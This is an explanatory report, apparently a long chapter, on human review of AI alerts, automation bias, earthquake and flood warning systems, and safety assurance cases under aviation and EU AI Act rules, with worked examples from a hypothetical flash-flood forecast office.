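Everyone in the Baltimore County chain reviewed alerts that the software had already raised, so if it had missed a real gun, they would have had nothing to review. In a lawsuit over the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, which killed a 16-year-old student, an injured student alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not identify the gunman's handgun before he fired. The court has not established this.

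People who review alerts can increase the number of missed weapons. Suppose a detector flags 80 of every 100 visible guns, and two reviewers in turn each wrongly dismiss 2% of the real ones they see. The police are then alerted to about 77 of the guns instead of 80. This may be worthwhile if the reviewers also remove thousands of false alarms, but a vendor should not describe the review as protection against missed weapons.

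Finding a detector's misses requires information from outside the detector. A school could test its cameras with replica guns when the building is empty, and staff can report what they see. In flood warning, a forecaster who checks only the creeks a model has flagged will never find the ones it missed. The reviewer in the opening example could catch some of the model's misses only because they studied every storm.

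### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. The two kinds of error it produces are failing to act because the machine raised no alarm and following the machine's advice even though other information contradicts it.

For *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When it gave wrong advice, about two thirds of responses followed it, although the other instruments were accurate and in view.

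Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones. On this evidence, the 60% in the opening example is not pessimistic for a reviewer who sees the model's answer first.

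A second reviewer may not solve the problem. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) repeated the flight experiment with two-person crews, and the crews made about as many of these errors as individuals did. Two people sharing a screen see the same misleading information, and each may assume the other is checking it.

Reviewers need enough time to compare each alert fully with its source. If that takes three minutes, one forecaster can check 20 drafts an hour. If a model produces 60 an hour during a storm, the forecaster has one minute for each and will only skim them. The agency then needs more reviewers, or it can have its forecasters check only the drafts that would trigger phone alerts and use fixed templates for the rest.

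Reviewers' training should include mistakes the system has actually made. A reviewer who sees one bad draft in 200 comes to expect good ones. Managers can plant errors in drafts, as in the test suggested earlier for the Missoula maps, with safeguards that prevent the release of those drafts. This keeps reviewers alert and shows the agency how well they catch errors.

Reviewers most need independent information when the model's output looks convincing. A forecaster can record a judgment from the radar and gauges before seeing the model's recommendation, so that any disagreement is visible. Because this takes longer, agencies could reserve it for decisions with severe consequences.

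The reviewer also needs authority to stop the output, and everyone who would act on that output must follow the reviewer's decision. The Baltimore County reviewers could cancel the alert in Omnilert's software but had no control over the police dispatch. A law that requires human oversight will achieve little if the reviewer cannot stop others from acting on the output.

### The Copenhagen dispatcher trial

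Reviewers can also trust a system too little. A dispatcher who recognizes a cardiac arrest can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Blomberg and colleagues found that a machine-learning model recognized 84% of cardiac arrests in recorded Copenhagen calls from 2014, while dispatchers recognized 73%. Their randomized trial, published in 2021, then tested whether live alerts from such a model would help dispatchers.

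The model analyzed 169,049 emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019 and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly assigned the flagged calls to two groups. Dispatchers saw an alert in one group and worked as usual, without an alert, in the other.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the model flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
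| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from about two points worse to seven points better, so alerts may still be useful. The trial does show that a model can outperform dispatchers on its own without making much difference to what they do.

One reason is that the model and the dispatchers tended to find the same cases. Dispatchers without alerts recognized 77.5% of all confirmed cardiac arrests but 90.5% of those the model flagged, so the alerts could add little. The other likely reason is that only about one alert in eight was for a real arrest. Dispatchers who saw alerts still failed to recognize 22 real arrests, perhaps because they had learned to discount alerts that were usually wrong.

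The trial is old, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) later extended the approach to stroke, training a model on calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline and testing it on helpline calls from 2021. The model found 63% of strokes, compared with 53% for the call-takers, and 25% of its alerts were correct, compared with 17% of theirs. But the study used recordings, as did the research that preceded the disappointing cardiac arrest trial. An agency considering such a tool should ask for results from dispatchers who used it on live calls.

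### Earthquake alerts without human review

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for anyone to approve an alert. Sensors near the epicenter detect the first waves, and computers send a warning ahead of the slower waves that do most of the damage. The slower waves travel at about 3.5 km a second, so they reach a town 70 km away in 20 seconds. If detection takes six seconds and delivery four, residents get ten seconds of warning. A person who took ten seconds to approve the alert would use up all of it.

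On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake early warning system for the West Coast, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and alerts reached phones in northern California. The Geological Survey deleted the event and confirmed that no earthquake had occurred. ShakeAlert's main methods use conventional signal processing, comparisons with precomputed shaking patterns, and satellite positioning. None is a trained neural network, so this was a failure of automation without AI.

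Such systems require agreement between sensors instead of human review. One of ShakeAlert's methods needs signals from at least four stations before it can raise an alert. Four unrelated faults within a few seconds would be extremely unlikely, so if a false alarm occurs despite this rule, engineers should look first for a shared cause.

The Japan Meteorological Agency requires data from at least two stations before it issues a public earthquake warning. This rule prevented a false public warning in August 2016, when a false signal at one station led the agency's system to estimate a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The estimate still went to specialist users and some phone apps. The rule did not prevent a mistaken public warning in January 2018, when two small earthquakes hundreds of kilometers apart struck at almost the same moment and the system treated them as one larger earthquake.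 Every station was reporting real shaking, so the two-station requirement was met.

Google's Android system detects earthquakes using the motion sensors in millions of phones. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, 2025) reported three false alerts among 1,279. Thunderstorms caused two of them. The third occurred because a mass notification made many phones vibrate at once, an error that the large number of phones did not prevent.

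The same system made a far more serious error in the other direction when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey on February 6, 2023. It estimated a magnitude below 5 and sent its most urgent warning to only 469 people. Google later changed the algorithm and reran the event, and the new version would have sent that warning to about 10 million. Engineers could correct the system only after the disaster, so for alerts this fast they have to review the system in advance by testing it on past earthquakes and simulated large ones.

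Automatic release is easier to defend for earthquake alerts than for the weapon alert in Baltimore County. Most people who receive a false earthquake alert lose a minute taking cover, and waiting for approval would make many correct alerts useless. A false weapon alert sends armed officers toward a teenager, and the Baltimore County reviewers needed only two minutes to reach the right answer.

### Fallbacks, output limits and voting

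ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers technical safeguards for AI in equipment that people depend on for safety. It states that existing safety standards can't fully cover some AI technology and describes ways to build a safer system around an AI component. Three of them suit public warning: switching to a system without AI, limiting the AI's outputs, and combining several models.

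A county that uses an AI flood forecast might fall back on a simple rule, such as warning whenever gauges record more rain than the flash flood guidance. To switch over, it needs a monitor that detects when the AI is failing. Suppose the AI misses 2% of floods, the monitor detects half of these failures, and the fallback then catches 90% of those floods. The county still misses 1.1% of all floods. Improving the monitor would help more than improving the fallback, because a monitor that detected 80% of the failures would lower the miss rate to 0.56%, while a perfect fallback would lower it only to 1.0%.

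The county could also run both systems all the time and warn if either one predicts a flood. It would then need no monitor, and misses would fall to 0.2% if the two systems' misses were independent, but the county would issue every false alarm from both. If the fallback relied on the same gauges and radar feed as the AI, it would be of little use when the feed went down. Staff also have to practice with the fallback, since a manual procedure that nobody has used for three years may not work in an overnight emergency.

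Output limits are simple rules that the AI component can't override. For example, software can reject negative rainfall values, or allow a model to raise a warning level but not lower it. These rules work well against absurd outputs but don't catch plausible mistakes. They can also suppress a correct forecast of an unprecedented storm, as a limit of 6 inches an hour could in a place whose record is 5.5. Software should send outputs beyond the historical range to a forecaster instead of discarding them.

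Voting combines the decisions of several models. The table assumes that each model misses 10% of floods, raises a false alarm on 1% of dry days, and fails independently of the others.

| Rule for issuing a warning | Floods missed | False alarms on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two models | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two models | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three models | 2.8% | 0.03% |

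Requiring two models to agree nearly doubles the misses, so it suits decisions where a false alarm is more dangerous than a miss, such as sending armed officers. Warning when either model predicts a flood suits hazards that are cheap to protect against. Requiring two of three models to agree produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single model, but only if the models are independent. If all three miss the same 5% of floods for a shared reason, no voting rule can bring the misses below 5%.

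Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An agency that uses a second language model to check a translated warning should therefore measure how many planted errors the second model catches, rather than assume that a model from another company provides an independent check.

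ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a vendor can follow its suggestions but cannot truthfully claim certified compliance with it. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, although it has less standing than a full international standard. A contract that refers to TS 22440 should name the part and the edition, because a draft can change before publication.

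### Combining different weather models

AI weather models also seem to share errors, which is unsurprising because many share training data or a basic design. In the tests described earlier, the older models all understated record winds, and both newer ensembles understated the peak winds of cyclones. A forecaster who consulted several of these models before a hurricane might get wind forecasts that agreed closely but were all too low.

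These tests show that the models share a tendency, but they do not measure how often the models miss the same flood. Still, agreement between two AI models is weaker evidence than agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one, because the physics-based model made different errors on extreme winds. For the same reason, a disagreement between the two types deserves a forecaster's attention.

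In December 2025, NOAA introduced a hybrid ensemble that pools 31 forecasts from its physics-based ensemble with 31 from a new AI ensemble. NOAA reports that the hybrid did better than either component on most measures in initial tests.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

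σ × √[(1 + ρ)/2]

Averaging reduces the error by only 2.5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 13% when it is 0.5. Adding a different kind of model can therefore help more than adding another of the same kind, even if it is no more accurate.

NOAA's result is good evidence for combining the two types in everyday forecasting, though it comes from the agency that built the system. It is weaker evidence about missed disasters. Both halves of the ensemble start from NOAA's analysis of the current atmosphere, so if that analysis misplaces a storm, all 62 forecasts may repeat the error. A better average score also doesn't show whether the hybrid predicts floods that the older ensemble missed.

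An agency can investigate that by listing which past floods each model missed. Suppose its physics-based model missed 6 of 20, and the agency wants to add a second model and warn when either one predicts a flood. One candidate missed only 4, but all of them were among those 6, so the pair would still miss 4. Another candidate missed 8 but shared only one miss with the physics-based model, so the pair would miss just one. The second candidate is the better safeguard even though it is less accurate on its own, provided that the agency can tolerate its false alarms.

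## The assurance case

Good test results for an agency's forecasts, messages and reviewers may not show whether using the system is justified. In an assurance case, the agency has to argue from those results that it is, in a form outsiders can challenge. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

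### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a county claims that its siren will sound whenever Mill Creek rises above 6 feet, and offers a log of 60 successful monthly tests as evidence. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to it. The county's argument is incomplete because a technician runs each test by pressing a button on the horn, but in a flood a water-level switch would have to trigger it. The county needs evidence that the switch works, which more button tests would not provide.

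A case also has context, which fixes what the claim is about, and assumptions, which it relies on without proof. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used way of drawing all these parts. Each kind of element has its own shape.

| GSN element | Shape | Siren example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The siren sounds whenever Mill Creek rises above 6 feet |
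| Strategy (an argument) | Parallelogram | Examine the switch, the wiring and the horn separately |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Log of 60 button tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The siren at the Water Street bridge, as installed in May |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The battery lasts through any power cut |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link the goal to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal shows reviewers that its support is incomplete.

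GSN also has symbols for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the night last spring when the creek flooded and the siren stayed silent. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that the button bypasses the switch. Because the siren failed in a real flood, the county has to repair it or weaken the claim. A proper test of the switch might resolve the doubt about the button.

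A clearly diagrammed assurance case can still contain poor reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

### Test reports, checklists and certificates

Test reports, checklists and certificates can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but they cannot replace it. A test report might record that a flood model predicted 90 of 120 floods, but that does not establish whether 90 is enough, whether next year's floods will resemble those, or how forecasters will use the output. A checklist records that staff took certain steps, but its author may not have had this model in mind. A certificate records someone else's decision, often about a product in general rather than one county's use of it.

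Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to relying on final tests. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in testing. A weather office that buys a finished model cannot see most of the decisions that went into it. It can ask the vendor for the records or make a narrower claim that its own tests can support.

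### The AMLAS method, stage by stage

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. The process has six stages, and each must produce an argument as well as the items in the table.

| Stage | What it must produce |
|---|---|
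| Scope | The safety requirements that fall to the model, and a description of the system around it and where it will operate |
| Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and evidence that they are the right ones |
| Data | Justified requirements for the data, three separate datasets, and the results of checking them |
| Learning | The trained model, a log of design choices, and results on internal test data |
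| Verification | Results on data the developers have not used, and a log of how the verifiers worked |
| Deployment | Results from testing the model inside the whole system, and a log of its erroneous behavior |

For a flood model, scoping might begin with a requirement that residents get a warning 30 minutes before the water reaches the first house. If the forecaster and the alerting system need ten minutes in total, the model has to flag the flood 40 minutes ahead. The next stage turns this into numerical targets, for instance that the model must flag at least 70% of floods that early, even when one gauge fails.

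AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A record made up mostly of summer floods could be accurate but unbalanced. The team divides the data into a development set for training the model, an internal test set for comparing versions, and a verification set. The developers keep whichever version does best on the internal test, so its score there is probably slightly too high. They must not see the verification set, so the result on that set is stronger evidence of the model's performance.

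A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the model misses floods in burned areas, the developers may need to collect more data and retrain it. Once they have studied the missed floods, those floods no longer count as unseen data, and the verifiers need new ones. An office with only 120 verification floods can repeat this only a few times.

AMLAS covers only the learned model. The office still has to make its own arguments about the forecasters who use the model and the messages that reach the public.

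### A case for a flash-flood adviser

A hypothetical forecast office wants to use an AI model in steep headwater basins, where runoff can reach a creek within an hour. Every ten minutes, the model gives the probability that each creek will flood in the next three hours. The office writes this top claim:

*The model is acceptably safe as advice to forecasters on flash floods caused by rain, up to three hours ahead, in steep headwater basins of 10 to 80 square miles with radar coverage and at least two working gauges. Forecasters examine every basin and make every warning decision, and the model cannot cancel or delay a warning.*

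These limits exclude floods from snowmelt and dam failures, and the office also rules out recently burned basins. The office defines "acceptably safe" as missing fewer floods than it would without the model, with at most 10% more false alarms. Five subclaims support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover the ways the model could contribute to a missed or late warning | A hazard analysis that forecasters and emergency managers have reviewed | Debris at bridges causes floods with less rain than the analysis considered |
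| 2. The data represent the basins and storms in the claim | Records of 400 floods in 60 similar basins, counted by season, slope and soil wetness | Almost none came from the remnants of tropical storms, which cause the region's worst floods |
| 3. The model meets its requirements on new storms | It flagged 90 of 120 unseen floods at least 40 minutes ahead | The 120 floods came from only nine storms |
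| 4. Forecasters miss fewer floods with the model, without too many extra false alarms | In a trial with replayed storms, they caught 80 of 100 floods with it and 72 without it, and false alarms rose by 6% | They become worse at catching the floods that the model misses |
| 5. The office will notice if the model deteriorates, and can work without it | Regular scores, practice without the model, and an agreed switch-off point | The vendor updates the model without telling the office |

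The doubt about subclaim 3 arises because the tests are not independent, as discussed earlier. The office can address it only by adding data from more storms or by weakening the claim. To investigate the doubt about subclaim 4, the office has to separate the trial's results for floods the model flagged from those for floods it missed.

| | Floods | Caught without the model | Caught with the model |
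|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the flood | 75 | 57 | 71 |
| Model missed the flood | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 80 |

The total supports the subclaim, but the middle row shows that forecasters caught six fewer of the floods the model missed when they worked with the model than without it, presumably because they paid less attention to creeks it rated as safe. The 14 extra floods they caught among those the model predicted outweighed this loss only because the model missed a quarter of all floods. If it missed more than about 44%, the forecasters would do better without it.

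That could easily happen in the tropical remnants that the data lack, so the doubt about subclaim 2 is also a reason to doubt subclaim 4. A reviewer who checked the subclaims one at a time might miss this connection. The office could repeat the trial with forecasters who record their own judgment first. It could also set the switch-off point well below a 44% miss rate. But with about 20 floods a year, the office might need most of a year to notice such a decline, so it should also disregard the model's advice whenever tropical remnants approach.

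### If the model issues warnings without a forecaster

If nobody reviews the model's output, the office has to defend the model's decisions instead of the quality of its advice, and the trial with forecasters no longer supports the top claim. On the figures above, the model alone would catch 75 of the 100 floods, slightly more than unaided forecasters but fewer than forecasters who had its advice. An automatic warning might still be better if it went out ten minutes sooner on creeks that rise in 30 minutes.

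The office would need new subclaims about everything a forecaster used to do:

- The probability that triggers a phone alert produces a tolerable number of false alarms.
- The software recognizes when a basin or storm is outside the model's limits, and calls a forecaster.
- Each message names the right creek and gives the right instructions.
- A lost data feed sets off an alarm in the office, and does not simply produce a map with no floods on it.
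- Someone can correct a false warning within minutes.

The second of these may be the hardest to support. A forecaster knows that a fire burned a hillside last month, but the software has that information only if someone has entered it. The office could gather evidence by running the automatic system silently for several seasons and comparing its decisions with the forecasters'.

A mixed arrangement could catch more floods than either. If the model issued its own warnings while forecasters kept watching every creek and added theirs, the office would catch 84 of the 100 floods, or 90 if the forecasters stayed as alert as they were without the model. But the office would have to accept all of the model's false alarms.

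### Aviation's approach to learned systems

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this tracing fails for a neural network. Training produces the network's weights, so no engineer can point to the weights that meet a particular requirement. Engineers also check that their tests have run every part of a program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage and the figure means very little.

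The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA classifies systems mainly by how much authority they have. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels, which the table lists with their flood-warning equivalents.

| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent in flood warning |
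|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to decisions | Software sorts archived radar images |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyze it or decide | The model advises forecasters |
| 2 | Makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight | The model issues warnings while a forecaster watches and can stop them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The model issues warnings overnight with nobody on shift |

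AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them (Levels 1 and 2). In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that explores Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Otherwise, EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk. The flood office could skip formal qualification only if its forecasters analyzed every basin themselves, and the trial above suggests that they might not.

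EASA's data requirements resemble those of AMLAS. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that an organization must define the conditions in which its system will operate, show that its data represent those conditions, and keep its training, validation and test data independent. The system may not keep learning in service. Developers can retrain it offline but must introduce the new version through a documented change.

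EASA calls the evidence about training "learning assurance". Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and will work on new data. In its concept papers, EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on data it has not seen, and for evidence that the operating conditions contain no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small cells and examining the data in each.

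This would be very demanding for floods. If the office divided rain intensity, soil wetness, slope, basin size and storm speed into ten intervals each, it would have 100,000 cells. Its 400 floods could fill at most 0.4% of them. The office would have to use much coarser cells and explain why floods within each one are alike.

EASA also limits how much can depend on a learned model. Aviation grades software from A to E, and failures at levels A and B could kill people. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at either level. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) similarly restricted the draft of ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, to level C and below, and to models that learn from labeled examples and then stay fixed. A language model, which learns mostly from unlabeled text, would be hard to fit within that scope.

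The US Federal Aviation Administration is starting from individual applications. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose it as a trial because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision, so both sides could work out what evidence they needed at little risk.

None of the European material was final in early October 2026. AVweb reported in September that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. That proposal had not appeared by September 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists ED-324 as a draft as of October 2, with publication planned for December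 31. Pilots may also resist parts of the framework. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that regulators should not grant AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations.

### What transfers to public warning

A weather office could adopt much of this before the rules are final. It could define where the model may operate, keep test data away from developers, freeze each version, and ask for more evidence as the model is given more authority. A notice from Britain's military aviation regulator, MAA (2025), similarly recommends that early uses be limited to fixed models within a defined operating domain.

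Aviation's limit on criticality is also useful for judging flood-warning models. A missed flash flood can kill several people, so a model that issued warnings with no backup would probably be too critical for EASA to accept yet. An advisory model might fall within the limit, provided the forecasters' own analysis is good enough to catch the floods it misses.

An aircraft operator can often avoid conditions that its system can't handle. A flood office can switch off its model, but the storm will still come, and storms outside the model's limits may be the ones that most need a warning. The office's assurance case therefore has to cover what happens outside those limits as well as inside them. Pilots also train on their equipment, whereas residents may first see a flash-flood warning when they need to act on it. Aircraft of one type share a design, but two creeks in the same county may flood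 for different reasons, so approving a model for one creek is weaker evidence that it will work for the other.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for very complex systems. That is true of aircraft as a whole, but DO-178C mostly governs how engineers write and check software, and does not require them to measure how often it fails. A flood office that copied DO-178C would get a disciplined development process and good records, but would still have to set its own limit on missed floods.

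### Cases for general-purpose AI

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have begun to use safety cases too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why traditional safety cases do not fit these models. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to compare the model's output with, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Suppliers may also update the model without the user's control or even knowledge.

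The first two problems are milder for the flash-flood model because it produces only probabilities, which the office can check against what the creeks did. They are much more serious for a language model that drafts warnings, because it can write almost anything and there are many acceptable ways to word an alert. The third problem affects any agency that buys its model as a service, and a contract requiring notice of every update would largely solve it.

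Feakins and colleagues find that most work on AI assurance cases focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, with little attention to the decisions that made it safe or to what happens after release. Under that approach, a model would count as safe because its developer had not found a problem. They recommend starting with a list of hazards and updating the assurance case from early design until the system is retired.

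### Whether assurance cases work

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that asking them to show a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence to the contrary.

The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Those who prepared the actual safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the work, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and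 did not make this clear to its customer.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that serves to approve a decision somebody has already made. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to make authors think about what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's defense ministry later considered and rejected the idea.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents, partly because industries tend to adopt them alongside stricter regulation and better engineering. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the method's claimed benefits. Such interviews can show that practitioners find the method useful, but not that it reduces deaths. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety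 cases for advanced AI because he thinks they are bad for clear thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much confidence an assurance case justifies. If the flood office were 95% sure of each of its five subclaims, and its doubts about them were independent, it could be 77% sure that all five were true. Without that independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. This range leaves out the chance that all five are true but the top claim is false because the office forgot a sixth. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results.

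Defenders of the method accept much of this but reply that better practice can reduce the bias. Authors can record every defeater they find and how they answered it, so that an empty list makes reviewers suspicious. In GSN, the Nimrod's unresolved hazards would have appeared as rows of hollow diamonds, but a contractor who wants to hide a gap can leave it out of the diagram.

Independent review is the usual protection against that. Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review by Tim Kelly, a developer of GSN, in which reviewers work out what the argument is, check its notation, check that it is complete enough to judge, and only then try to defeat it. Many reviewers never reach the last stage. An air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may comment mainly on its presentation. A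 flood office could avoid this by keeping the case short, and could pay a neighboring office's forecasters to look for defeaters. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of checked cases, which would help counties that cannot afford a full review.

The flood office should also reopen and update the assurance case after a new model version, a wildfire, the loss of a gauge or a serious missed flood. Otherwise, staff may rely for years on claims that are no longer true.

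These practices are sensible, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is no better than the evidence for safety cases in general. The flash-flood example is a more modest argument for the method. Each test result looked acceptable on its own, and the office recognized the danger from tropical remnants only when it asked how the data affected the forecasters.

### Language models as reviewers

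Reviewing an assurance case takes time and expertise that few agencies have, so some researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review cases from health care, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most models produced fairly good reviews. But the models sometimes hallucinated or gave comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that people still have to refine the results.

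All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Also, the study's numerical scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not how many dangerous flaws they found, so a review could score well on all three without mentioning that 120 floods came from nine storms.

An agency can measure how well a model reviews an assurance case by planting flaws in the case, as it would for a human reviewer. If the model finds 18 of 20 notation errors but only 4 of 20 gaps in the reasoning, it can save people time on notation that they can spend trying to defeat the argument.

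## Legal duties and approval for operational use

An agency can write an assurance case for any AI system, but the law requires evidence only for certain uses. The European Union and the US federal government both define those uses mainly by what depends on the system's output. Both cover emergency call sorting but are much looser on weather forecasting, so a weather service has to set most of its own conditions for putting a model into operation.

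### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. The list is exhaustive, so a dangerous use that is missing from it does not qualify this way until the European Commission adds it.

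Two entries matter most for public safety. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders, prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these entries to dozens of examples. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach. They classify three kinds of tool fairly clearly.

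Software that assigns a level of urgency to calls to 112, Europe's emergency number, is classed as high-risk. So is software that only listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, as the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model did. Both are high-risk even when a person makes the decision, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose.

Software that transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d) because it does not evaluate or classify the call. But a transcript that omits the "not" from "he's not breathing" could do as much harm as misclassifying the call.

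A European version of San Diego's non-emergency line would be a harder case. The Commission suggests using the definition from telecommunications law, which describes an emergency communication as a request to an emergency call center for emergency relief. A noise complaint does not meet this definition, but some people with emergencies call the non-emergency line by mistake. A tool designed to recognize those calls and transfer them is arguably classifying emergency calls.

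The European Commission puts general disaster forecasting outside point 5(d). A weather model used by forecasters therefore falls under that point only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders.

Two of the Commission's examples show how narrow this distinction is. A wildfire system that predicts a fire's spread and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people still make the decision. A system that interprets wildfire or flood data to help position firefighters in advance is exempt, because it does preparatory work that analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm. If the commander nearly always accepts the output, both systems have much the same effect on where firefighters go.

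The exemption comes from Article 6(3), which also covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, and the detection of patterns in past decisions. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider, usually the developer, decides whether its own system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

An AI model that advises forecasters on floods would therefore not be high-risk. Even a model that sent flood alerts to phones with no forecaster involved would probably fall outside point 5(d), because it would be warning residents, not dispatching responders.

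A flood model could still be high-risk under point 2 if a road authority used it. The Commission's examples include AI that links water levels to lock management for road traffic. But the government must have formally identified the operator as critical, and weather services are not among the sectors in point 2.

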